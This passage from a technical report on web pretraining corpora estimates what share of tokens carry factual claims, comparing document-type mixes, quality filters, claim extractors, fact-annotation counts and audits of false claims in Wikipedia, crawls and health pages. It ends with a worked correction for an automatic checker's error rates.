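| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Truncated page | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Legal notice | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

About 31 percent of the tokens in the cleaned crawl are in documents that mainly assert facts. The middle group, which mixes factual claims with chat, is larger than the other two combined. Depending on how much of it consists of factual claims, the factual share could be anywhere from 31 percent to about 87 percent. Sorting documents can't narrow this range much, because the claims and the chat are often in the same paragraph.

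Personal blogs alone hold more than a fifth of the tokens. A blog post about a holiday may include when the ferry left and what the room cost, as well as how the sunset looked and whether the trip was worth it. Product pages are also hard to sort, because much of their text is advertising but they also list sizes, materials and prices, which a buyer could check. Moving product pages to the last group would raise that group's share from 13.5 to 25.0 percent.

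Creative writing, including fiction, poems and song lyrics, makes up only 1.9 percent of the tokens in this crawl. Adding a large collection of books could raise that share considerably. Source code is also rare in this corpus, and a mixture with a separate code collection would need its own row.

Labeling errors matter more for small formats than for the groups. If the classifier wrongly labeled one percent of all other text as encyclopedia-style articles, that format would gain almost one percentage point on a true share of a few percent. If the mislabeled pages were news reports or essays, most of the error would disappear from the group's subtotal, since these formats belong to the same group. Confusing blogs with essays would affect the subtotals more, because it moves text from one group to another.

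### What quality filters change

The FineWeb-Edu filter raises the share of documents that mostly assert facts from about 31 to 53 percent, while the DCLM filter leaves that share almost unchanged. Under the FineWeb-Edu filter, encyclopedia-style articles become more than four times as common and academic writing more than three times, while product pages fall by almost two thirds and user reviews almost vanish. The DCLM filter also increases nonfiction and encyclopedia-style articles, but it cuts news articles by more than half and favours comment sections, transcripts and creative writing.

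Educational filtering also changes the mix of subjects. Wettig and colleagues found that it raised science and technology from 4.1 to 15.8 percent of the tokens and health from 6.5 to 14.3 percent, and cut entertainment from 8.1 to 1.6 percent. People make mistakes more often on some subjects than on others, so this shift could change the divergence share even within one kind of document.

To find out how much of each filter's benefit comes from its mix of topics and formats, the researchers copied only those proportions and chose pages at random within them. They then trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on these pages and tested them on nine question-answering tasks. The proportions alone gave 84 percent of the FineWeb-Edu filter's average gain, but only 35 percent of the DCLM filter's. Much of the DCLM filter's gain must therefore come from choosing among pages with the same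 topic and format, and the table can't show how the pages it keeps differ from those it rejects.

Choosing individual pages matters for FineWeb-Edu too. Wettig and colleagues report how well models predict ordinary crawl text as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. Perplexity was 12.1 for a model trained on the unfiltered crawl, 14.7 for one trained on the FineWeb-Edu selection, and 12.9 for one trained on text that matched only the selection's category proportions. The full filter raised the loss by about 0.28 bits per token and the proportions alone by about 0.09, so most of the change in the text happened within the categories.

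Neither filter checks whether a page is true. A clear, well-organised lesson can score highly for educational value and still teach a mistake, and Wettig and colleagues note that their topics and formats don't capture factual errors. A single score can also miss simpler problems. Idahl and colleagues examined 10,000 documents from each of Nemotron-CC's five quality tiers and found that some in the "high" tier were heavily commercial or contained little information.

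Developers can also set the proportions directly. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixes and used the results to predict which formats would most improve performance on a chosen benchmark. In the mix recommended for MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, 39 percent of the tokens come from mostly factual documents, largely because the share of academic writing is raised to 16.8 percent. In the mix for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, only 22 percent do, because tutorials and blogs make up more than half of the tokens. Two developers can therefore start from the same crawl and one can train on almost twice as much mostly factual text as the other, even before either adds books or code.

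### Pages written by machines

People wrote almost all of the web text that the table describes. Wettig and colleagues drew it from a pool whose last snapshot, according to *Essential-Web v1.0*, dates from week 49 of 2022. ChatGPT had come out days earlier. Some pages will have come from machine translation, templates or older text generators, but few could have come from a modern chatbot.

*Essential-Web v1.0* adds 12 snapshots from 2023 and 2024, for a total of 101. If all snapshots contributed equally and a language model wrote half the text in those 12, machine-written text would make up about 6 percent of the corpus. Both assumptions are illustrative, and the result is probably too high for those years, since a new snapshot also includes pages that people wrote long before. A corpus that relies mainly on pages first published in 2025 or 2026 could contain a much larger share of machine-written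 text.

The document labels don't identify these pages. Hojel and colleagues' list of document types includes "machine-generated", but their examples of it are placeholder text and garbled strings. A fluent article by a language model would most likely get the label of whatever it imitates, such as a blog post, a product page or a news report.

Some developers add machine-written text on purpose. MegaMath Web Pro, a mathematics set, consists of web pages rewritten by a Llama model. In tests by Hojel and colleagues, a model that finished its training on this set answered 41.4 percent of MMLU's mathematics questions correctly, compared with 32.3 percent for a model that finished on the best set of unrewritten pages. About 78 million of the three billion documents that Idahl and colleagues labelled come from SYNTH, a collection of artificial instructions and conversations.

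When a language model writes the page, the route from fact to token is longer than the F → B → X of a human author:

F → beliefs of many earlier authors → their texts → model → X

When a model writes a page, there may be no single person whose belief explains the word. Predicting the word only requires knowing what the model would write given its instructions, whether or not the model has beliefs. For these pages, "the author's expected belief" can therefore mean the answer a reader would expect the model to give.

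How well this works depends on how people use the system. If someone asks a model to rewrite a page, the dates and names will mostly come from the original author. If someone drafts a text with a model and checks each figure, that person's beliefs still influence the final version. When a program fills in a page of match results from a database, the facts can reach the page without anyone believing them first. If someone publishes a thousand model-written articles without checking them, they add nothing after the prompt, so only the model's tendencies and the wording of the request explain the errors.

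Errors on machine-written pages may be more uniform than human ones. A thousand people who misremember a date will probably give many different wrong years, while one model may repeat the same wrong year on a thousand pages. Consistent errors are easier to predict than scattered ones, as in Krestnikov's experiments. At the same error rate, machine-written pages could therefore add more to the divergence share, provided the context lets a reader recognise which system wrote them.

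The opposite can happen when developers have trained a system to avoid popular misconceptions. Suppose such a system writes an advertisement for a memory course and correctly says that people use all of their brains. A reader who thinks an ordinary advertiser wrote it expects "10 percent", so the token is truth-decided. But if the reader recognises the system, they expect the correct figure, and the truth no longer differs from the expected belief.

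## From documents to claims to fact-bearing tokens

Sorting pages by kind doesn't show how much of a mixed page is factual. The next two steps are to find the sentences on each page that make checkable claims, and then the fact-bearing tokens in those sentences, such as the year in "The bridge opened in 1887". Researchers have built tools for both steps, mostly for other purposes, and the tools give very different answers.

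### Sentences that assert something

A checkable claim is a statement presented as true that evidence could in principle confirm or refute. Many sentences on an ordinary page don't qualify, including questions ("When did the bridge open?"), instructions ("Turn left at the bridge") and opinions ("It's the prettiest bridge in the county").

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives rules for people who label such sentences. A sentence counts if any part of it could be objectively verified and is specific enough for a fact-checker to know what evidence to look for. Opinions, advice, speculation, interpretations and broad generalities don't count, and sentences that only introduce a list usually don't either. Many sentences contain both kinds of material. For example, if a sentence says that two states introduced incentives for renewable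 energy and that this highlights the importance of sustainability, only the part about the incentives is checkable.

Whether text makes a claim can depend on its context. The bullet point "Investing in renewable energy sources" is advice under a heading about what businesses should do, but a claim under a heading about what one company did last year.

Hedged sentences and instructions can depend on facts even when they aren't strictly checkable claims. Someone who writes "The bridge may have opened in 1887" hasn't committed to the year, but they chose it because of some evidence, and a reader who knew the real date would probably predict the year better. "Boil the eggs for eight minutes" isn't a claim either, but the word "eight" depends on how eggs cook. An estimate that excludes all hedged sentences and instructions will therefore miss some fact-sensitive tokens.

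Reported speech involves two possible claims, that someone said something and that what they said is true. "The mayor said that the bridge opened in 1887" is accurate if the mayor said so, even if he was wrong. Knowing what the mayor said helps most in predicting the year, and the real opening date helps only as a clue to what he said. Sometimes a reader can't tell who is making a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence that cites CNN on the merits of solar power and ends with a forecast that could be CNN's or the writer's.

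### How claim extractors work

Fact-checking systems use claim extractors to break a text into short statements that software can look up one at a time. The recent ones are mostly sets of instructions for a large language model. Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, Claimify, works in three stages:

1. Selection: the model decides whether a sentence has any verifiable content, and removes the rest. From a sentence about neutron stars that spin at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it keeps the figure and drops the adjective.
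2. Disambiguation: the model checks whether readers would agree on what words like "they" or "next year" refer to, and whether the grammar allows more than one reading. If the context doesn't settle the meaning, it discards the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear.
3. Decomposition: the model splits what remains into claims that make sense on their own.

The researchers ran Claimify and five other methods on the same 6,490 sentences, using the same GPT-4o model for all of them.

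| Method | Sentences found to contain a claim (%) | How it treats a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 40.4 | One prompt either lists the claims or reports that there are none |
| Claimify | 58.3 | Selects, disambiguates, then splits |
| AFaCTA | 70.9 | Several prompts vote on whether it contains objective information |
| Factcheck-GPT | 71.5 | Sorts it into factual claim, opinion, non-claim or other |
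| DnD | 96.5 | Splits it into claims, with no instructions for claim-free sentences |
| SAFE | 98.7 | Splits it into claims, with no instructions for claim-free sentences |

The model was the same throughout, so the spread from 40 to 99 percent must come from the instructions and from how much surrounding text each method supplied.

Three people also labelled the sentences. The researchers then excluded about 9 percent of them, which were either fragments, references and other unusable lines or sentences that Claimify had found too ambiguous. Of the 5,900 that remained, 63 percent contained a claim. The share of the full set would be between 57 and 66 percent, depending on how many of the excluded sentences contained a claim.

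These labels explain the extremes in the table. SAFE extracted something from 93.5 percent of the sentences that people had labelled as claim-free, and DnD from 97.3 percent, so their high figures don't show that nearly every sentence makes a claim. VeriScore almost never found a claim where people saw none, but it missed about a third of the sentences they labelled as containing one. Claimify agreed with the human labels on 91.8 percent of sentences. But one of the paper's authors was among the labellers and settled their disagreements, so some of this agreement may reflect a shared idea of what a claim is.

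Human labellers don't fully agree either. Their Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score on the same scale as Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final round, after they had discussed their differences.

Counting claims instead of sentences makes the disagreement worse. DnD produced 29,036 claims from this text and Claimify 12,533. As Metropolitansky and Larson point out, there is no natural place to stop splitting. For example, "California banned plastic bags" also implies that at least one state has banned them and that California exists, and each of these could be counted as a separate claim.

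### From chatbot answers to web pages

The sentences came from BingCheck, a collection of 396 responses in which Microsoft's Copilot used web searches to answer users' questions. These responses differ from a web crawl in ways that could raise or lower the figures. They contain no holiday diaries, reader comments or shop listings, which are common in a crawl. But chatbot answers often include general advice and sentences that introduce a list, which the labelling rules exclude. Metropolitansky and Larson suggest testing extractors on other material, such as political speeches and social media.

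The share of sentences that contain claims can also differ from their share of tokens. In another test, the researchers divided sentences into pieces of information and labelled each piece as verifiable or not. Their published accuracy figures imply that about 79 percent of the pieces were verifiable, compared with 63 percent of the sentences. This calculation covers only the four-fifths of sentences where the two kinds of label agreed. It suggests that sentences with claims hold more information than the others. They are probably longer too, in which case they would make up more than 63 percent of the tokens.

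### What annotators find in human writing

Linguists have long labelled how firmly writers commit to what they describe. In an event-factuality corpus, annotators take each word that refers to an event, such as "opened" or "siege", and record whether the text presents the event as certain. According to *Neural models of factuality* (2018), FactBank marks events as certain, probable or possible, and as positive or negative. *MAVEN-Fact* (2024) uses five labels: certain to happen or have happened, certain not to, possible, possibly not, and unknown.

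*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that the training part of MAVEN-Fact contains 73,939 mentions of events in 2,913 documents, which the paper describes as news articles. Annotators marked 71,274 of the mentions, or 96.4 percent, as events that certainly happened or certainly did not. Of these, 2.1 percent were marked as certainly not having happened. An article may be accurate when it reports that a meeting did not take place, so the 2.1 percent is not an error rate.

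Annotators label only words for events, so the 96.4 percent leaves out any greeting or opinion that mentions no event. It therefore doesn't mean that nearly all of the text consists of claims. *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors* (2021) notes that newswire sentences tend to describe things that happened, which skews the labels in several of these corpora. One collection it surveys draws on weblogs, emails and other web text, which is closer to what a crawl contains.

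Hedging looks much more common when the unit is a sentence. *Crude Oil-related Events Extraction and Processing* (2022) describes Wikipedia paragraphs used in a 2010 hedge-detection competition. The training set had 2,484 uncertain sentences out of 11,111 (22 percent), and the test set had 2,234 out of 9,634 (23 percent). A long sentence can describe several events with certainty and hedge only one detail, which may explain part of the gap with MAVEN-Fact. The paragraphs also may not be typical of Wikipedia.

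Other corpora label whether a claim is worth checking, based on public interest, possible harm or relevance to a topic. Metropolitansky and Larson consider this criterion subjective. It is also too narrow here, because it excludes fact-bearing tokens that nobody needs to check, such as the departure time of a blogger's ferry.

None of these collections was designed to represent a web crawl. To measure the share directly, people would need to label every sentence in a few hundred pages of each format under one set of rules, then weight the results by tokens. Without that measurement, results from the four extractors that allow for claim-free sentences suggest that 40 to 72 percent of sentences in informational prose contain a claim. Blogs and product pages could easily fall outside that range.

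### Finding the tokens that carry the fact

Most tokens in a claim don't depend on its particular fact. In "The bridge opened in 1887", anyone who knows English can guess that "in" or "on" is likely to follow "opened", but only someone who knows about the bridge can predict "1887" with confidence. There are three practical ways to find tokens like "1887", and each produces different errors.

The easiest way to find fact-bearing tokens is to have software mark every name, date and quantity. *LMEnt* (2025) did something similar for a pretraining set of 3.6 billion tokens and found 400 million mentions of people, places and other entities, or about 11 per 100 tokens. Many of these mentions add no new fact. At least 82 million were found only through coreference resolution, which links expressions such as "she" or "the city" to what they refer to. These expressions show what a sentence is about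 but not what it claims. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes training on text in which placeholders replace names, so this kind of marking is possible for billions of tokens.

Marking names and numbers also misses facts expressed in ordinary words. When the pupils in the falling-ball example write that the two balls landed together, the crucial word is "together", and the sentence may contain no name or date. A single "not" can reverse a claim. *AFCS* (2026), which concerns generating training text from known facts, defines an atomic fact as a minimal assertion that can be verified against a passage. Such a fact can belong to a table row, a list item or a section of a page, without involving a named entity. Missing these facts may matter most for the truth-decided share, since many misconceptions are about what causes what, or whether something works.

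A better way to catch such words is to replace the fact with a false alternative and see which tokens change. If the text said the balls landed "separately", only one word would change. *KgPLM* (2020) instead used this kind of replacement to train a model, partly on text in which software had swapped factual phrases for wrong ones, with new wrong ones on each pass through the data.

However, the result depends on which alternative is chosen. Suppose a tokenizer splits the year 1887 into "18" and "87". Changing it to 1878 alters one token, and changing it to 1923 alters two. If the alternative is that the town never built a bridge, almost the whole sentence changes. It makes sense to require an alternative of the same type and the smallest possible edit, but someone still has to decide what counts as the same type. Replacement also marks repeated facts. If a page gives the opening year three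 times, it marks all three mentions, although the first makes the other two easy to predict.

Comparing a model's loss with and without the fact most closely matches the definition of the fact-sensitive share. One computes the loss on each token from the context alone, then again with a paraphrase of the fact added, and marks the tokens where the loss falls by more than some threshold. This method finds ordinary words as well as names, and it leaves out repeats because the model can already predict them from the context.

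But someone has to supply the fact. *LM-CORE* (2022) retrieved facts from a knowledge base to help a model predict hidden names. It left out sentences beginning with words like "he" or "they", because these often gave too little information to identify the missing name. Much web text also concerns things that no encyclopedia records, such as ferry times. The fact's wording matters too, because supplying the original sentence would make every token easier to predict, including "the". And if the model has already memorized the fact, supplying it doesn't help with prediction, even though a reader who lacks it would benefit.

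### A measured saving from supplied facts

In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built language models that look up facts while they write. Before each factual phrase, the model produces a marker, and software searches an index for a matching piece of text and inserts it. The model then continues writing, using that text as context. The researchers compared these models with ordinary ones of the same size trained on the same Wikipedia text, testing both on 1,000 Simple English Wikipedia articles.

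At 360 million parameters, the ordinary model had a perplexity of 14.0 and the model with lookups had 10.5, which is lower by an average of about 0.42 bits per token. At 135 million parameters, the perplexities were 14.4 and 11.8, a difference of about 0.29 bits per token.

We can't tell from an average saving how many tokens it came from. A saving of 0.42 bits per token could come from 8 bits on 5 percent of the tokens or 2 bits on 21 percent. The figure is also uncertain in both directions. The markers are already in the right places in this test, so the model doesn't have to predict when a fact comes next, which makes the measured saving too large. But the ordinary model has memorized some of the facts, which makes the measured saving too small.

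Each lookup returns a claim from a page in the index, and that claim may be a common mistake. The experiment therefore measures how much text depends on the content of claims, whether or not they are true.

### Two texts, token by token

Two short texts show how the procedures differ. The encyclopedic one shortens an example from Feldman and colleagues' instructions to their annotation model: "Stefan Gierowski (21 May 1925 – 14 August 2022) was a Polish painter."

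The product description is invented: "This lovely oak stool is perfect for any kitchen. It stands 65 cm high, holds up to 120 kg and comes in three colours. Order today and give your home a fresh new look!"

For simplicity, each word, number and punctuation mark counts as one token, although a real tokenizer would probably split "Gierowski" into several. Each replacement is of the same type as the original, such as another date or another kind of wood. The last column is a judgement about what a reader could predict better, not a measured loss.

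| Tokens | Number | Marked as name, date or quantity | Changed by replacement | Easier with the fact supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Encyclopedic sentence** | **16** | **9** | **8** | **7 or 8** |
| Stefan Gierowski | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 May 1925 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 14 August 2022 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Polish | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| painter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "was", "a" and punctuation | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
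| **Product description** | **38** | **6** | **4** | **3 or 4** |
| oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 65, 120, three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| cm, kg | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| today | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other words and punctuation | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the encyclopedic sentence, the painter's name doesn't count as a fact about him, because it only identifies the subject and the page title has already given it. "Polish" may not count either. A reader who sees the name might guess the nationality with a probability of 0.8, and raising that to nearly 1 saves only about 0.3 bits, which might fall below the threshold. A looser rule for alternatives would mark more tokens, because if Gierowski were still alive, "was" would become "is" and the second date would disappear.

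In the product description, marking quantities captures "cm" and "kg", which would stay the same if the stool were taller or stronger. It also captures "today", a date expression but not a fact about the stool, and misses "oak". A title such as "Oak kitchen stool" would make "oak" easy to predict in the text below it.

Counted by replacement, half of the tokens in the encyclopedic sentence are fact-bearing, compared with about 11 percent in the product description. The share of claim sentences is a poor substitute for this count. In the product description, two of the three sentences contain a checkable claim, and they hold 27 of the 38 tokens, or 71 percent, but only four of those 27 tokens are fact-bearing.

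### Counts from annotated training text

The opening line of a biography is unusually dense with facts, so one can't apply its 50 percent share of fact-bearing tokens to a whole encyclopedia. The best available evidence for a whole encyclopedia comes from projects that mark facts throughout a pretraining corpus.

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) wanted small models to look up specific facts in a database instead of memorizing them. They separate common knowledge, such as the fact that Napoleon had a birth date, a birthplace and a mother, from the specific date, place and name. Their annotation model records each specific fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769. Training then leaves the looked-up copy of the value out of the loss, so the model isn't rewarded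 for memorizing it.

Zhao and colleagues relate this to *Rho-1*, a 2024 project that found some tokens are more useful to train on than others. However, a token can be useful for training without carrying any fact, because it can teach a model grammar or reasoning.

Counts of facts also vary with the method. Zhao and colleagues extracted 54.6 million facts from a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. Feldman and colleagues rebuilt that method with a better annotation model, applied it to whole articles instead of the first 1,024 tokens of each, and got about 145 million. They also developed their own method, which counts any phrase that answers a question someone might search for, without requiring a named entity and a fixed relation. With it they found about 240 million phrases, or roughly eight per 100 tokens.

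A closer check gave a lower density of facts. Feldman and colleagues took roughly the first 512 tokens of 25 Wikipedia articles and used a language model, Claude Opus 5, to judge the annotations and look for missed facts, then examined several articles by hand. This gave 723 facts in at most about 12,800 tokens, or just under six per 100 tokens. The annotation models had found all but 19 of these facts, but about 11 percent of their annotations were duplicates or not real facts. The opening of an article is probably denser than the rest, so the rounded total of 3 billion tokens may be too low.

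The researchers also annotated 90 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, the crawl filtered for educational value. Wikipedia and FineWeb-Edu together gave about 2.2 billion phrases. Subtracting Wikipedia's phrases leaves FineWeb-Edu with a little over two per 100 tokens, about a quarter of Wikipedia's density.

Converting phrases to tokens requires the average number of tokens per phrase, which the paper doesn't report. The four marked phrases in the Gierowski sentence average two tokens, and longer phrases such as "the Gulf of Mexico" raise the average. The ranges below are this report's own calculations and assume two to four tokens per phrase.

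| Text | Phrases per 100 tokens | Fact-bearing tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, whole corpus | 8.0 | 16 to 32 |
| Wikipedia, checked article openings | 5.6 | 11 to 23 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.2 | 4 to 9 |

The annotation rules lower the count by excluding anything an educated adult would know without looking it up, such as the capital of France, although such words count toward the fact-sensitive share. They also set a target density, roughly that of hyperlinks in a well-edited encyclopedia article, so the count partly reflects the researchers' choice of target. The rules raise the count by widening a phrase until it makes sense alone. In the product description they would probably mark "65 cm", "120 kg", "three colours" and "oak", which is seven tokens where replacement finds four.

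The quality check covered only Wikipedia, so the FineWeb-Edu figure is less certain. An ordinary cleaned crawl has fewer encyclopedia-style and academic pages, which should lower the density, but more product pages, whose sizes and prices should raise it.

These percentages are fact-bearing tokens as a share of all tokens in a corpus, including tokens in questions, opinions and chat. Multiplying them by the share of sentences that contain a claim would correct for the claim-free text twice.

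## Auditing the corpus for false claims and unreliable sources

Researchers have audited web text for factual errors in two ways. Claim-level audits compare individual statements with evidence. Source-level audits sort websites or publishers by reliability and count their pages.

Only a claim-level audit can measure an error rate directly, because reliable sites make mistakes and unreliable sites publish many true sentences, if only by naming real people, places and dates. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 percent of the claims in a corpus come from unreliable sites and a fifth of those are false, while 1 percent of all other claims are false. The overall error rate is then about 1.4 percent, and roughly 70 percent of the false claims come from reliable sites. Source-level audits can cover far more text, though, because one rating applies to every page on a site.

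### Comparing claims with one another

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, a Google team (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) audited websites claim by claim, using 2.8 billion facts that 16 programs had extracted from over two billion web pages by July 2014. Each fact has a subject, a relation and a value, such as Barack Obama, nationality, USA. The team wanted to score every site by the probability that a value it gives is correct.

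The extraction programs made this difficult because they often misread pages. In the team's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Together, five programs extracted "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times from these pages. A simple count would make the two answers look equally likely.

The team's method therefore estimates the accuracy of the sites and the reliability of the programs together. It starts by assuming that each site is right 80 percent of the time. It then works out which facts each page probably states and which values are probably true, scores each site by how many of its values seem true, and repeats the process with the new scores. It gives less weight to a program whose output often conflicts with the other programs' output.

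Dong and colleagues scored 5.6 million websites. The most common score was about 0.8, and 52 percent of the sites scored higher. Because 0.8 was also the default starting value, a site with little evidence for or against it could stay close to that score, so the result doesn't show that a typical site gets a fifth of its facts wrong. The team checked ten facts from each of 100 sites that scored above 0.9, and every site had at least nine right. Fifteen popular gossip sites all scored in the bottom half. The scores seem to rank sites sensibly, but they don't give an error rate for the web.

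An earlier study by the same group, *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (2015), shows how much extraction mistakes can distort the result. The researchers compared extracted claims with Freebase, a database of manually verified facts, and only about 30 percent of those they could compare were correct. They examined 25 of the false claims by hand and found that only one was stated on a web page. Most of the others were mistakes by the extraction programs, such as confusing the Broadway show *Les Misérables* with the novel.

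These figures allow a rough estimate of the pages' own error rate. If 70 percent of the extracted facts were false and the pages had actually stated 4 percent of those, then the pages' false statements made up 2.8 percent of all extracted facts, compared with 30 percent that were true. About 9 percent of the correctly extracted facts would then be false. But this estimate depends on a single case out of 25, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from under 1 percent to about 32 percent.

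Newer audits use language models to search for evidence and people to confirm what the models find. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built CLAIRE, a system that takes a statement from Wikipedia and searches the rest of Wikipedia for anything that contradicts it. They drew 700 facts at random from the English edition of 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed that 23 contradicted something else in Wikipedia, which is 3.3 percent of the sample (99 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 5.0 percent). The researchers treat this as a minimum because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions.

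In one example, the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier received a title in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates it 23 years earlier, to the year he was born. In a separate collection of 331 contradictions, 54.7 percent were conflicts between numbers, and in 42 percent of those the numbers differed by only one, often in a date. Because such mistakes are scattered, they add little to the divergence share.

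A contradiction rate also differs from an error rate. When two statements conflict, the one in the sample may be correct. If every contradiction paired one true statement with one false one, about half of the 3.3 percent would be false. Some contradictions come from different definitions, so neither statement has to be wrong. But CLAIRE can't find a false statement that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts.

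The team reports more contradictions in history articles (17.7 percent of facts) than in mathematics articles (5.6 percent). This breakdown is rough, since the sample has only 23 confirmed cases. A higher rate in history is still plausible, because history articles contain many dates and figures that editors copy from different books.

Both projects treat agreement between texts as evidence of truth. If most websites repeated a mistake, the Google method would tend to score it as correct, unless Freebase or a similar database contradicted it. CLAIRE would find no contradiction if every Wikipedia article repeated the mistake. These audits are therefore weakest on shared mistakes, which matter most for the divergence share.

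### Health advice in a training corpus

Comparing pages with evidence from outside the web avoids this problem. *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, describes a contest for search systems in which people judged web pages against medical advice. The pages came from an uncleaned version of C4, a collection that Google used to train the language model T5. This version contains over one billion English pages from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl.

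The organisers wrote 50 questions about treatments, such as "Should I apply ice to a burn?", and used a credible medical source to decide whether each treatment helps. Half of them do. Ice on a burn does not, although the organisers note that many people use it. Seven research groups then submitted 71 sets of search results. Assessors read the highest-ranked pages and recorded whether each was useful, whether it supported the treatment, and how credible it seemed. The organisers told them not to refer to the official answer, so that it wouldn't affect their reading of a page.

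A page counted as incorrect if it was useful to someone asking the question but contradicted the official answer. Pages that took no side counted as neither correct nor incorrect. The assessors had time for 35 of the 50 questions and found harmful pages for 32 of those.

The contest showed that wrong advice on these questions was easy to find. The organisers compared each system's results with an ideal list of helpful pages and an ideal list of harmful ones. Ordinary keyword search scored 0.122 for similarity to the helpful list and 0.144 for the harmful one. These results can't be used to estimate what share of C4's health pages are wrong, because the organisers deliberately chose many treatments that don't work and the assessors saw only pages that search systems had ranked highly.

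The pages are now more than seven years old, but researchers still use the judgements. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) uses them to study language models that answer health questions from retrieved documents. Here, the collection is most useful as a source of test cases. Putting ice on burns is a mistake many people share, unlike most of the errors in Wikipedia. A researcher could count how many pages recommend ice in a random sample of C4 pages about burns, and so measure the error rate for at least one common belief.

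### Why a model's rating is not a fact-check

Human assessors couldn't finish even 50 questions, so one alternative is to have a language model rate the whole corpus. *Essential-Web v1.0* labels each of its 23.6 billion documents for technical correctness. One could treat the share of tokens in low-rated documents as the share of false text.

This would be misleading. The label describes a whole page, so it doesn't show whether one sentence in a good article is wrong. The half-billion-parameter model that produced the labels also doesn't check the page against other sources. It can't determine whether a town bridge opened in 1887 or 1878, so a well-written page with the wrong year will look as correct as one with the right year. A clumsy page with accurate figures may look worse than both.

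The rating can also repeat popular mistakes. The labelling models learned from web text, so they may rate a false claim as correct if most pages repeat it. Using them to measure how much knowing the truth helps predict web text would therefore be partly circular.

Looking up evidence helps automatic checkers but doesn't make them reliable. Semnani and colleagues tested several fully automatic systems on statements that people had labelled. The best system would rank a statement that contradicts the rest of Wikipedia as more suspicious than one that doesn't about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These statements were harder to judge than ordinary text because the researchers had selected ones that looked likely to have contradictions. Still, this result is why they used CLAIRE to help human judges instead of replacing them.

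### Correcting for the checker's own mistakes

A checker can miss false claims and wrongly flag true ones. When false claims are rare, wrong flags cause more trouble, because there are so many true claims that the checker could flag by mistake.

If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, a checker that catches 80 percent of false claims will flag 40 of them. If it also flags 3 percent of the 950 true claims, that adds 28.5 on average. The checker then flags 6.9 percent of all the claims, and only 58 percent of those it flags are false. Reporting the flagged share as the error rate would overstate the actual rate of 5 percent by more than a third.

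The correction needs three numbers. Let q be the share of claims that the checker flags, s the share of false claims that it catches, and f the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. If p is the true share of false claims, then

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With the figures above, this is (0.0685 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.05, which recovers the true rate of 5 percent. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

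The table applies this checker to corpora with different error rates.

| Claims that are false (%) | Claims that the checker flags (%) | Flagged claims that are false (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 3 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 21 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 58 |
| 20 | 18.4 | 87 |

From the first row to the second, the true error rate rises tenfold, but the flagged share rises only from 3.1 to 3.8 percent. At such low error rates, most flags are the checker's mistakes.

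The correction's accuracy depends on the estimates of s and f, and at low error rates f matters more. Suppose the checker flags 6.85 percent of claims, as before. The formula gives an error rate of 6.2 percent if we wrongly estimate f at 2 percent, and 3.8 percent if we wrongly estimate f at 4 percent. Misjudging s by ten percentage points in either direction changes the result by less than one point.

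Measuring f precisely takes many checks. If the checker flags 15 of 500 claims that people have verified as true, the estimate of f is 3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 4.5 percent. Putting those limits into the formula gives an error rate from 3.1 to 6.8 percent, even before allowing for uncertainty in q and s.

Semnani and colleagues avoided part of this problem by having people review every flagged statement. The review was necessary because only 52 percent of CLAIRE's flags, which covered 6.3 percent of the sample, were right. Of the 677 statements it had not correctly flagged, CLAIRE wrongly flagged 21, or about 3.1 percent, which is close to the rate in the invented example.

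Reviewing the flagged statements removes false alarms but doesn't find the contradictions that the checker missed. If CLAIRE caught 80 percent of the contradictions, the real rate would be 4.1 percent instead of 3.3. To measure what a checker misses, people also have to review some statements that it didn't flag. In the 5 percent example, about 1.1 percent of the unflagged claims are false, so reviewing 500 of them would find only five or six false ones.

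s and f can also vary with the text. A checker tested on encyclopedia articles may flag far more true claims in forum posts, where people write loosely and leave out context. It will probably also catch fewer popular misconceptions than isolated mistakes, since much of the evidence it finds may repeat the misconception. An audit should estimate s and f separately for each kind of document and, if possible, for popular misconceptions and isolated mistakes.

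### False claims and claims nobody can check

An audit needs a category besides true and false for claims that the available evidence can't settle. In the Google project, Dong and colleagues could compare only 26 percent of the extracted facts with Freebase. Freebase had no value for the rest, so the researchers left them out instead of counting them as false.

Even their rule for the remaining facts could label a true fact false because Freebase was incomplete. If Freebase gave a different value for the same subject and relation, they treated the extracted fact as false. This works for a date of birth, but it fails when Freebase lists only one of a person's two children and a page correctly names the other.

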